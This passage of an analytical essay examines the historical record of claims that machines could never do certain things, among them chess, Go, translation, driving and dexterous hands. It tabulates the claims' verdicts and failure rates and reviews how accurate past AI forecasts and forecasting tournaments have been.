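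The company's own staff produced these figures, and estimates for human drivers are uncertain because people don't report every crash. Serious crashes are so rare that the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 99 per cent. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so we can conclude almost nothing about deaths from 56.7 million miles. The cars also drove mostly in warm cities with little snow. Brooks reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

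Waymo's driving record also depends partly on people. Remote staff answer the cars' requests for advice, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers have left open. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help, but Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but the software sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked intersections.

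Brooks describes another failure near his home. A car tried three times to squeeze past a lorry with a long load sticking out of the back, and each time he walked towards the car to make it retreat. He thinks any human driver would have seen what was happening and turned round.

Levy and Murnane's claim *failed but was right about the methods of its day*. Today's self-driving cars rely on trained networks to recognise other road users and predict what they will do, which nobody could write rules for. The claim was only partly right about the earlier methods, because the cars of 2007 managed the left turn on closed streets mostly with written rules. The stricter claim that self-driving cars need human helpers is *standing so far*.

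### Why hands have held out longest

A car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while Brooks counts around 80 joints in a humanoid robot. A hand also has to touch things, with a force that changes from one moment to the next, whereas a car has to avoid contact. Brooks has long distinguished a *situated* machine, which responds to what is happening around it, from one that is also *embodied*, which feels the effects of its own actions. He thinks robot companies are training machines that are merely situated. If he is right, driving was automated first because a car can do well with cameras and other sensors that work at a distance.

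Practice in the physical world is also slow and expensive. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, and a system looking for a proof can discard thousands of bad attempts without damaging anything. A robot has to practise in real time and can break things when it fails. Simulators help a great deal with walking, but less with handling soft or slippery objects, whose behaviour is hard to calculate.

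Robot hands are also limited by their hardware. Brooks notes that the standard hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for general industrial work.

None of these reasons involves living nerve cells, and nobody discussed here claimed that skilled hands need them. Remote operation gives a rough test. When a person controls a humanoid from a distance, a human brain makes the decisions, but the robot is still slower and clumsier than the operator's own hands. The lack of a biological brain therefore doesn't explain the clumsiness. The operator cannot feel what the robot touches and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them.

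## Why the claims failed, and why some held

Knowing whether a claim failed or held is not the same as knowing why. Robot hands, for instance, have fallen short for reasons unrelated to living nerve cells. To learn from the record, a forecaster therefore needs the reason for each outcome and a question to test whether that reason applies to a new claim.

| Outcome | Reason | Question for a new claim | Cases |
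|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Machines could do the task without the ability people use for it | Can anyone describe a program that would meet the standard without this ability? | Chess without general intelligence; early successes on Winograd schemas |
| Failed | The argument was sound for the programs of its day, and the author stretched it to all computers | Does the argument still work for a program that learns? | Dreyfus on everyday problems; Bar-Hillel on translation |
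| Failed | The author relied on how it feels to do the task | Is the evidence about the task, or about the experience of doing it? | Intuition in Go; insight in mathematics |
| Failed | A machine could learn the skill from data, though nobody could state it | Do enough examples of the skill exist? | Recognising objects; turning left across traffic |
| Not testable | The argument put no limit on performance | If the argument is right, what will machines be unable to do? | Searle's Chinese Room; Taube on chess |
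| Held | The author named a method and what it lacked | Has anyone supplied the missing ingredient? | Exhaustive search in Go; hand-written common sense |
| Held | The author named a short date | How far behind are the best machines, and how fast are they catching up? | Levy's chess bet; Brooks's robot predictions |
| Held | Training data for the skill are scarce | Could someone record or generate enough practice? | Robot hands |

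Some claims belong in more than one row. Bar-Hillel's, for example, also fits the row about learning from data.

### Inferences that went wrong

Hofstadter and Kasparov knew that strong chess players can also talk about books and history. But people have all these abilities together, so nobody had ever seen great chess skill on its own. One can check whether a task requires a particular ability by trying to design a program, however impractical, that would meet the standard without it. If the task has fixed rules and a clear score, the program might use search, and if the right answers tend to go with certain words or textures, it might learn those associations. Failing to think of such a program proves little, since Levesque wrote his schemas to rule out the shortcuts he knew about and another one still worked.

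Arguments against the programs of the day often depend on the claim that a programmer would have to do something impossible. Dreyfus's programmer would have to list every fact that might affect a horse race, and Bar-Hillel's would have to write an encyclopedia. A forecaster can replace "a programmer" with "a trained network" and check whether the claim is still true. Neither of these is. Armstrong and colleagues thought Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons and went wrong mostly by pushing his predictions to extremes.

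People's reports of their own thinking are also weak evidence for these claims, because people can't observe most of what produces a good move or a good idea. Around 1950 the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables very briefly and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they couldn't identify the syllables when questioned. If people can't say what they are responding to in so simple a task, a Go player's feeling that a move came from deep intuition is poor evidence about what Go requires.

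Arguments that put no limit on performance lead readers to a different mistake. Nothing a machine does can refute such an argument, but readers draw a forecast from it, and the forecast fails. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem is an example. Armstrong and colleagues found that it tacitly assumes a program running on a real machine behaves like an ideal reasoner who has already proved everything its axioms allow. Actual programs, like people, have limited time and can hold inconsistent beliefs and still function.

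### Knowing more than we can tell

The row about learning from data takes an old argument against thinking machines and uses it to explain how engineers built them. The argument comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who had debated with Turing in Manchester. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) pointed out that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how, or while believing a completely wrong explanation. A rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt, but nobody learns to cycle by memorising this rule. Similarly, people can pick out a familiar face among a million and usually cannot say how they do it. Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit*, and wrote elsewhere that "we can know more than we can tell".

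In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the MIT economist David Autor observed that ordinary programming means telling a computer exactly how to do a task, so people cannot program a task they cannot explain. His example is recognizing a chair, for which a list of traits works no better than it did for a cat.

But people can also pass on a skill without putting it into words, as Polanyi's own examples show. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers can't describe the skill, so the students have to discover it for themselves from one picture after another, and in the end they can't describe it either. Engineers get round the difficulty in much the same way when they train a neural network on examples instead of giving it rules. Autor noted the irony that the programmers can't find out from the trained program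 why it does what it does.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider the ability to learn from experience the profound difference between modern AI and earlier machines. Before modern AI, they write, the main "tools" that could do this were work animals. They argue that almost all automation, from sewing to running assembly lines, has done things once thought uniquely human, so they reject the more common view that this makes AI new.

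Philosophers still disagree about why people cannot fully explain what they know how to do. The sociologist Harry Collins thought that for skills like cycling the obstacle is practical, because physics can fully explain the skill but people cannot calculate fast enough to use the explanation. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down as rules, and cites the decades that engineers spent trying to do so for expert systems. Their failure doesn't settle the question, because they would also have failed if the rules could be written down but the list was far too long. Forecasters don't need to settle it, since training requires no list of rules on either account.

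A forecaster needs to know whether examples of the skill exist. According to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), Dreyfus held that computers could never drive cars, for much the same reason that Levy and Murnane gave about turning left. But sensors can record what happens on the road and how good drivers respond.

People still make the same argument. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (August 2026) pointed to a Forbes article that relies on Polanyi's paradox and cites Autor. A machine might learn to match executives' hunches even if they can't explain them. A better reason for doubt is that there are few examples to learn from. An executive makes few very large decisions, and the results take years to appear and depend on much besides the decision. If the claim holds for a while, it will probably be for that reason.

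### Claims that held

A claim that a method will fail without a particular ingredient is a conditional forecast, so it can stay true even after machines master the task. For example, exhaustive search has still not produced a strong Go program, though other methods have. Such a claim is useful mainly for identifying what to watch for. Once someone supplies the missing ingredient, the claim is no longer a reason to expect machines to fail.

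A short deadline also protects a claim, as it did for Brooks, because a delay for any reason makes the forecast right. A sceptic who wins a ten-year bet has shown good judgement about the pace of research, but the win is almost no evidence that machines will never succeed.

Scarce data can hold machines back for a long time. Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Tacit Knowledge Acquisition*, point out that people have never written down or said everything they know, so some of it is missing from language models' training data. But scarcity can end if companies pay people to record themselves at work, or if programs generate their own practice data where results can be scored, as they did in Go.

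Engineers can also work around a skill that machines lack by changing the surroundings, which Autor calls *environmental control*. Robots install windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position, while people replace broken ones on cars already in use. In warehouses that used an early robot system, the robots carried whole shelves to human workers, and only the workers handled the goods. In 2014 Google's driverless cars depended on detailed maps prepared by hand, and Autor compared them to a train on invisible tracks. A claim about a skill can therefore hold while machines take over much of the job that used it, so a forecaster should decide at the start whether the claim is about the skill or the job.

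### When machines do it differently

Some critics would reject this sorting. They think many of the claims never failed, because the machines do something else that happens to give the same results on a test. Mitchell describes the mechanism as *shortcut learning*. A network learns an association in its training data that leads to right answers for the wrong reasons, and its answers go wrong when the association no longer holds. Much of the evidence fits this view, because the machines fail in places where people who have the ability usually do not. The best Go programs lose to a trick that amateurs can learn, faint patterns make image classifiers mistake a panda for a gibbon, and translation systems gave two male nurses a feminine noun.

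But a difference in how machines work doesn't by itself support the critics. Turing considered the objection that a digital computer can't mimic the nervous system exactly, because the nervous system varies continuously while the computer moves between separate states. He compared the computer with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations with moving parts. If asked for the value of pi, the analyser gives a slightly inexact answer that a digital computer can't predict. But the computer can answer 3.14 a little over half the time and a nearby number otherwise, and an interrogator comparing their answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

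The same test works for a forecaster, who has to ask whether the difference will show under the conditions the forecast covers. It often will when the forecast concerns one of these:

- *Transfer.* A good score on one task is weak evidence about a neighbouring task if the machine might have relied on something peculiar to the first.
- *Reliability.* Autor reported that some researchers expected learning programs to be right on average and to miss many of the most important exceptions. One serious mistake in a thousand sentences matters little to someone reading foreign news, but it matters a great deal on medicine labels that nobody checks.
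- *Unusual conditions.* Rare events and deliberate attacks take a machine away from its training data. Copies of one model also share the same weakness, so they can all fail at once, whereas a hundred people would make a hundred different mistakes.

The difference matters much less when people can check the result. A proof that passes a sound checker is valid whatever process produced it, and a win at chess counts however the player chose its moves. The difference also matters little when a task has ordinary conditions and errors do little harm. The comparison has to include human weaknesses too, because people get tired and distracted and machines do not. Crash rates are a fair measure for driverless cars because they count the failures of both human drivers and machines.

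The critics' reply saves a claim only if the claim was about the ability and not the result. Kasparov said no machine would beat him, and one did. When the claim was about the result, the reply is best treated as a new claim, that machines will fail under certain conditions, and its defender should name those conditions. Specific weaknesses often disappear. In 2014 Autor doubted that a program trained on pictures would understand what a chair is for, and so why a traffic cone makes a bad seat. Chatbots that accept pictures can now explain this. But repairing one weakness can leave others, as happened with the Go programs, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a machine with no known weaknesses has none.

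### The optimists' matching errors

Optimists went beyond their evidence as much as sceptics did. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten people could make significant progress in two months on problems such as language and abstraction. They assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, which Polanyi denied. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers went wrong by concluding that, because they could capture part of a concept in a formal model, they could capture the rest. Dreyfus concluded from the failures of the same early programs that no digital computer would do better.

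Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Mitchell attributes forecasts like this to four fallacies, and sceptics made a corresponding error for each one.

One fallacy is to treat every success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Journalists and companies described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and GPT-3 in these terms. Stuart Dreyfus said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hofstadter and Kasparov also tied narrow skill to general intelligence, but they concluded that a machine without general intelligence would lose at chess. GPT-3 was in fact a step towards more general systems, because its successors kept and extended its method, whereas Deep Blue's method led to little outside games.

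Another mistake is to assume that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. Simon said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise your mother, and so dismissed the faster processes that proved difficult for machines. Sceptics made the same mistake about Go when they inferred from its depth for human players that machines would not master it for a century.

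Mitchell takes the name of the next fallacy, the *wishful mnemonic*, from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves that it understood. Mitchell extends this to benchmarks. After programs beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. Sceptics have trusted labels too. Levesque and his colleagues called their schemas a test of common sense, and had to withdraw the label when programs passed.

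The last fallacy on Mitchell's list is that intelligence is all in the brain. It leads people to expect human-level AI once computers match the brain's capacity. Mitchell's example is the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought machines would need about as many connections as a brain to understand documents at a human level, and trusted hardware engineers to provide them. Sceptics who said that thinking needs a body or living tissue were also generalising from human beings, the only example they had. Later results count most against this part of Mitchell's list, since larger networks without bodies became far better at handling documents.

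Mitchell also expected AI to keep alternating between periods of enthusiasm and "winters" of lost confidence and funding. No winter has come in the five years since. The optimists' past errors were good evidence that their confidence was unjustified, but not that progress would stall again.

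## Counting the record without bias

A forecaster who knows why a claim failed still needs a base rate to estimate how often such claims fail, and how soon. A base rate is how often something happened in a group of similar past cases, called the reference class. Here, the reference class is claims by a named person, in a known year, that machines or some kind of program could not do a particular thing, or would not do it before a certain date.

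### Twenty-nine claims and their verdicts

Some entries required judgment. A claim that rules out every digital computer counts as a substrate claim even if its author, like Kasparov, never said what a computer lacks. Bar-Hillel's claims count as method claims because he left room for machines that learn. Nobody can test Penrose's strict claim, so his entry is the prediction that a forecaster can draw from his argument. The fifth column gives the year a machine clearly met the standard, which could be wrong by two or three years for the language tasks. A sceptic's date claim gets the verdict *held* if its date passed before a machine met the standard, because it can then no longer fail.

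| Claimant | Year | Kind | What machines could not do | Met | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | 1949 | Substrate | Converse like a person | 2025 | Failed |
| Lucas | 1961 | Substrate | See truths no program can prove | – | Not testable |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Substrate | Master chess | 1997 | Failed |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Substrate | Translate and solve loosely defined problems | 2024 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
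| Kasparov | 1989 | Substrate | Beat the chess champion | 1997 | Failed |
| Penrose | 1989 | Substrate | Solve hard new problems in mathematics | 2026 | Failed |
| Dreyfus | 1972 | Body | Have common sense without a human life | 2025 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
| Brooks | 1990 | Body | Reason and converse without sensors and motors | 2023 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
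| Bar-Hillel | 1954 | Method | Translate novels as well as a good published translator | No | Standing so far |
| Bar-Hillel | 1960 | Method | Translate ordinary prose as well as a professional | 2024 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
| Watanabe | 1974 | Method | Recognise patterns without human aid | 2021 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | Method | Beat anyone at chess with a program that only plays chess | 1997 | Failed |
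| Winograd and Flores | 1986 | Method | Interpret words as the situation requires | 2023 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
| Fotland | 1997 | Method | Play strong Go by exhaustive search | No | Standing so far |
| Frank Levy and Murnane | 2004 | Method | Turn left across traffic | 2020 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Method | Learn from text alone to give useful answers about new situations | 2023 | Failed |
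| LeCun | 2022 | Method | Learn from text that pushing a table moves what is on it | 2023 | Failed |
| Brooks | 2025 | Method | Match human hands without data on touch | No | Standing so far |
| David Levy | 1968 | Date | Beat him at chess by 1978 | No | Held |
| David Levy | After 1994 | Date | Beat top Go players before about 2035 | 2016 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
| Hut | 1997 | Date | Beat top Go players within about a century | 2016 | Failed but right about the methods of its day |
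| Hofstadter | 2018 | Date | Translate superbly in the near future | 2024 | Failed |
| Brooks | 2018 | Date | Get around almost any US home before 2026 | No | Held |
| Brooks | 2018 | Date | Have dexterous hands on general sale before 2030 | No | Standing so far |
| Marcus | 2024 | Date | Do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | No | Standing so far |
| Jefferson | 1949 | Meaning | Write a sonnet out of felt emotion | – | Not testable |
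| Taube | 1960 | Meaning | Play chess in the sense that people do | – | Not testable |
| Searle | 1980 | Meaning | Understand by running a program | – | Not testable |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Meaning | Grasp meaning from text alone | – | Not testable |

Sorted by kind, the verdicts are:

| Kind | Claims | Failed | Failed but right about the methods of its day | Standing or held | Not testable |
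|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Body | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Method | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Date | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Meaning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

All seven substrate and body claims that anyone could test have failed. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two of the seven are about chess and four more are about everyday language and knowledge. Among claims without a date, the only ones that have not failed are method claims, which rule out less.

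### From a list to a yearly rate

Seventeen claims remain after excluding the meaning claims, Lucas's claim, and the date claims, which can no longer fail once their deadlines pass. Of these 17, 14 (82 per cent) have failed. That percentage counts a claim from 1949 the same as one from 2025, although the older one has had 76 more years to fail.

Claim-years correct for this. A claim-year is one year during which one claim was open to being refuted. Kasparov's claim was open from 1989 to 1997, so it contributes 8 claim-years, and Fotland's, still standing after 29 years, contributes 29. The rate is then

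rate per year = claims that fell ÷ total claim-years

The 17 claims add up to 586 claim-years, so the rate is 14 ÷ 586, or 2.4 per cent a year. The rate since 2012, when a neural network first won the ImageNet contest, uses only the years from then on, so Jefferson's claim contributes 13 claim-years instead of 76.

| Period | Claims that fell | Claim-years | Rate a year, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
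| 1949 to 2026 | 14 | 586 | 2.4 |
| Before 2012 | 3 | 450 | 0.7 |
| Since 2012 | 11 | 136 | 8.1 |

If claims are proved wrong at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that a given claim is proved wrong within five years is 1 − (1 − r)⁵. That chance is 11 per cent at the rate for the whole period and 34 per cent at the rate since 2012.

These figures are less exact than they look. Anyone who picks 2012 as the starting year knows that the failures came after it, and picking 2000 instead cuts the recent rate to 4.2 per cent. Adding Descartes's claim about conversation lowers the rate for the whole period from 2.4 to 1.5 per cent, even though the claim failed, because it stood for 388 years first. The rate since 2012 stays at 8.1 per cent.

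Omitting a few recent cases matters more. If the list left out five claims from 2012 that still stand, including them would add 70 claim-years and no failures, and the failure rate since 2012 would drop to 5.3 per cent. If it instead left out five claims that failed within a year, such as published examples of chatbot mistakes that the next model corrected, including them would raise the rate to 11.3 per cent. Five extra cases can therefore move the five-year chance of failure anywhere between 24 and 45 per cent.

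### What spoils the count, and some repairs

People remember claims that failed spectacularly. They quote Kasparov's "impossible" because Deep Blue beat him, but nobody collects the dull, correct remarks that some program would not work. The best way to correct this bias is to score lists of claims written before the results came in, such as Turing's 1950 list of machines' supposed disabilities. Machines now learn from experience, make mistakes, use words properly and do new things, but no test settles whether one can fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing's full list contains far more untestable claims than a list of famous failures does.

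Recent claims have also had little time to fail. Counting claim-years partly corrects for this, since Brooks's 2025 claim about touch adds only one year to the total. It does not correct for machines tending to master easier tasks first. The three method claims still standing concern novels, exhaustive search and hands, and a rate based mostly on other tasks probably overstates how soon these claims will fail. Recalculating the rate from claims similar to the one being assessed would correct for this, but the new rate would rest on fewer cases.

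Claims about the same task are not independent. All three claims that failed before 2012 failed in a single chess match. Language models trained on text refuted eight of the eleven that have failed since, so those eight are closer to one event than to eight. A forecaster can merge claims about the same task, dating the merged claim from the earliest one and counting it as failed when the last one fails. This leaves ten merged claims, of which seven failed in 427 claim-years, or 1.6 per cent a year. Since 2012, six have failed in 98 claim-years, or 6.1 per cent a year. Even the merged count overstates the number of independent failures, because one advance can refute claims about several tasks.

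The hardest bias to correct comes from the compiler's own choices. A compiler who enjoys seeing sceptics proved wrong will find more cases of it, and the verdict on a claim can depend on whether the compiler reads it as being about "conversation" or "understanding". It helps to write the inclusion rule before searching, to ask someone with the opposite sympathies to compile a second list, and to publish both lists with their sources. If the lists give different failure rates, the forecaster should report the range.

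### The optimists' dates

The same rules apply to people who said that machines would succeed. In 1957, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years: that a computer would become the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict |
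|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation, as a rule 30 per cent of the time | About 2000 | Met in 2025 | Failed |
| Dartmouth organisers | 1955 | A significant advance on language, abstraction or similar problems in one summer | 1956 | No such advance that summer | Failed |
| Simon | 1957 | Computer chess champion | 1967 | Met in 1997 | Failed |
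| Simon | 1957 | Important new theorem | 1967 | Met decades later | Failed |
| Simon | 1957 | Music that critics value | 1967 | Not met by then | Failed |
| Simon | 1957 | Most psychological theories written as programs | 1967 | Never met | Failed |
| Simon | 1960 | Any work a man can do | 1980 | Not met | Failed |
| Summer Vision Project | 1966 | Much of a visual system, able to name objects | August 1966 | Took about half a century | Failed |
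| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Not met by the late 1990s | Failed |

Every entry failed, and the gaps between the expected and actual waits are large. Turing expected 50 years and it took 75. Simon expected 10 years for chess and it took 40.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its time. Its organisers had built or programmed computers, split the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. But IBM's 701, which one of them had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected to build AI on such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

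The Summer Vision Project was more modest than its reputation. Papert planned to use students' summer jobs to build a significant part of a visual system, not to solve vision by September, and to start with simple scenes of separate objects. The project still failed to meet its own goal of having the programs name objects by matching them against a list of known ones.

The most quoted line from Marvin Minsky, who ran the MIT laboratory with Papert, comes from a 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach, in which Minsky predicts a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and that an engineer who had spent time with Darrach complained of imaginary quotations. The article also gets Turing's first name wrong, calling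 him "Ronald". A careful compiler would leave this quotation out. Minsky's 1961 remark that machines "may" surpass people within a lifetime is also a poor entry, because it is compatible with any outcome.

Muehlhauser's verdict on Simon's 1960 forecast is more lenient than the one in the table. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as working in rough surroundings and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage is about which jobs it pays to leave to people, so people can have it even in work that machines do better. Simon wrote that machines would be technologically capable of doing these jobs too, and in 1980 they were not.

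### How typical the famous forecasts were

In a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tested the common argument that AI has always been oversold, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and looked up many predictions in their original context.

He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Afterwards, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that companies could sell. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn colleagues against promising too much.

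On this account, there was one period of general overconfidence rather than a repeating cycle. Muehlhauser describes his findings as impressions, but a 1972 survey supports him. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent, who turned out to be right, expected them later than that. Minsky and Simon, who are easier to quote, were much more optimistic than these colleagues.

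A table of failed predictions could also count the same person several times. I. J. Good, the statistician who foresaw Go programs that learn, guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not be built before 2000, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years. All three forecasts failed, but they are successive versions of one person's opinion.

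*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the largest collection of such forecasts. Two researchers had gathered 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern, so "about twenty years from now" is very weak evidence of the actual date.

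Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column recording how a person reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. Some people, including Brooks and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. They agreed with the correction, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54 per cent of the predicted dates were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers.

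Grace's group, AI Impacts, also cleaned the list by removing duplicates and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. These and other corrections, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, cut the list from 95 predictions to 65. All six predictions from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, that would happen by luck only 1.6 per cent of the time, so the early optimism was probably real.

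They then compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, and the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. People with a striking opinion are more likely to publish it. This presumably applies to sceptics too, so a list of quotations will contain too many people who said "never" and too many who said "soon". Even among experts, opinions may lean early, because people who think AI is close have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts that bias at decades.

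### Forecasts with probabilities attached

A forecaster who gives a probability can be partly right, and across many questions we can check whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about a tenth of the time.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from 6.9 per cent to 12.7 per cent by June 2022. It rose to 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90 per cent chance. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which measured resistance to deliberately altered images.

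Steinhardt then made forecasts himself. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that accuracy on MATH reached 69.6 per cent by June 2023, near the middle of the range he had forecast. He ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by AI experts and, last, two groups of *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and world events.

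A larger test was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts, per cent | Superforecasters, per cent |
|---|---|---|
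| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

Multiplying the probabilities the superforecasters assigned to the four results gives about 3 in 100,000, but that exaggerates their error. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so the error was closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Simply extending the current trend was more accurate than the typical individual in either group, and the median forecast of the whole group did not clearly beat it.

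Researchers also underestimated AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), machine learning experts surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out that November.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who thought that human-level AI was fairly close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. They expected a best score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7. Their forecasts were too low on cybersecurity tasks (62 against 82) and too high on a set of programming tasks (88 against 80.9). They were also much too low on the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies,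 expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probability as 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof a year later.

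Yet a forecast of almost zero for 2027 may score well. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a Millennium Problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. He gave 2 per cent for 2027 and 40 per cent for 2030. On a related Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median of 17 forecasts was still December 2035 in June 2026, but that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

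The panel's latest views on general AI come from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

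The panel's short-range forecasts quickly became outdated. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured a preview of an Anthropic model at just over three hours.

### Why a failed "never" does not support "soon"

Simon and Dreyfus were both wrong about chess. Simon's deadline passed in 1967, and Deep Blue refuted Dreyfus's claim thirty years later, in 1997. A claim that machines will never do something fails whether they do it in five years or in fifty, so the failure of such claims is not evidence of how soon machines will do something new.

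The claim-year rate doesn't support short dates either. Even at 8.1 per cent a year, about two claims in three survive the next five years. Human-level AI is also a claim about many tasks at once. Suppose ten tasks remain and each has a 34 per cent chance of being achieved within five years. If they were independent, the chance of achieving all ten would be about 1 in 43,000. If they were always achieved together, it would be 34 per cent. The real chance is somewhere between, because one advance can settle several tasks, but it can never be higher than the chance for the hardest task. Anyone who predicts a short date therefore needs evidence about that task, which is probably skilled use of the hands if the definition of human-level AI includes physical work.

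A good recent record doesn't settle the matter either, because forecasters who were right about the next year's test scores have disagreed by decades about later developments. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

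## Weighing a sceptical argument made today

A forecaster has to judge a new argument that machines will fail at something before the outcome is known. It helps to take six steps in order and write down the answer at each one, because people who choose an estimate first are good at finding reasons for it.

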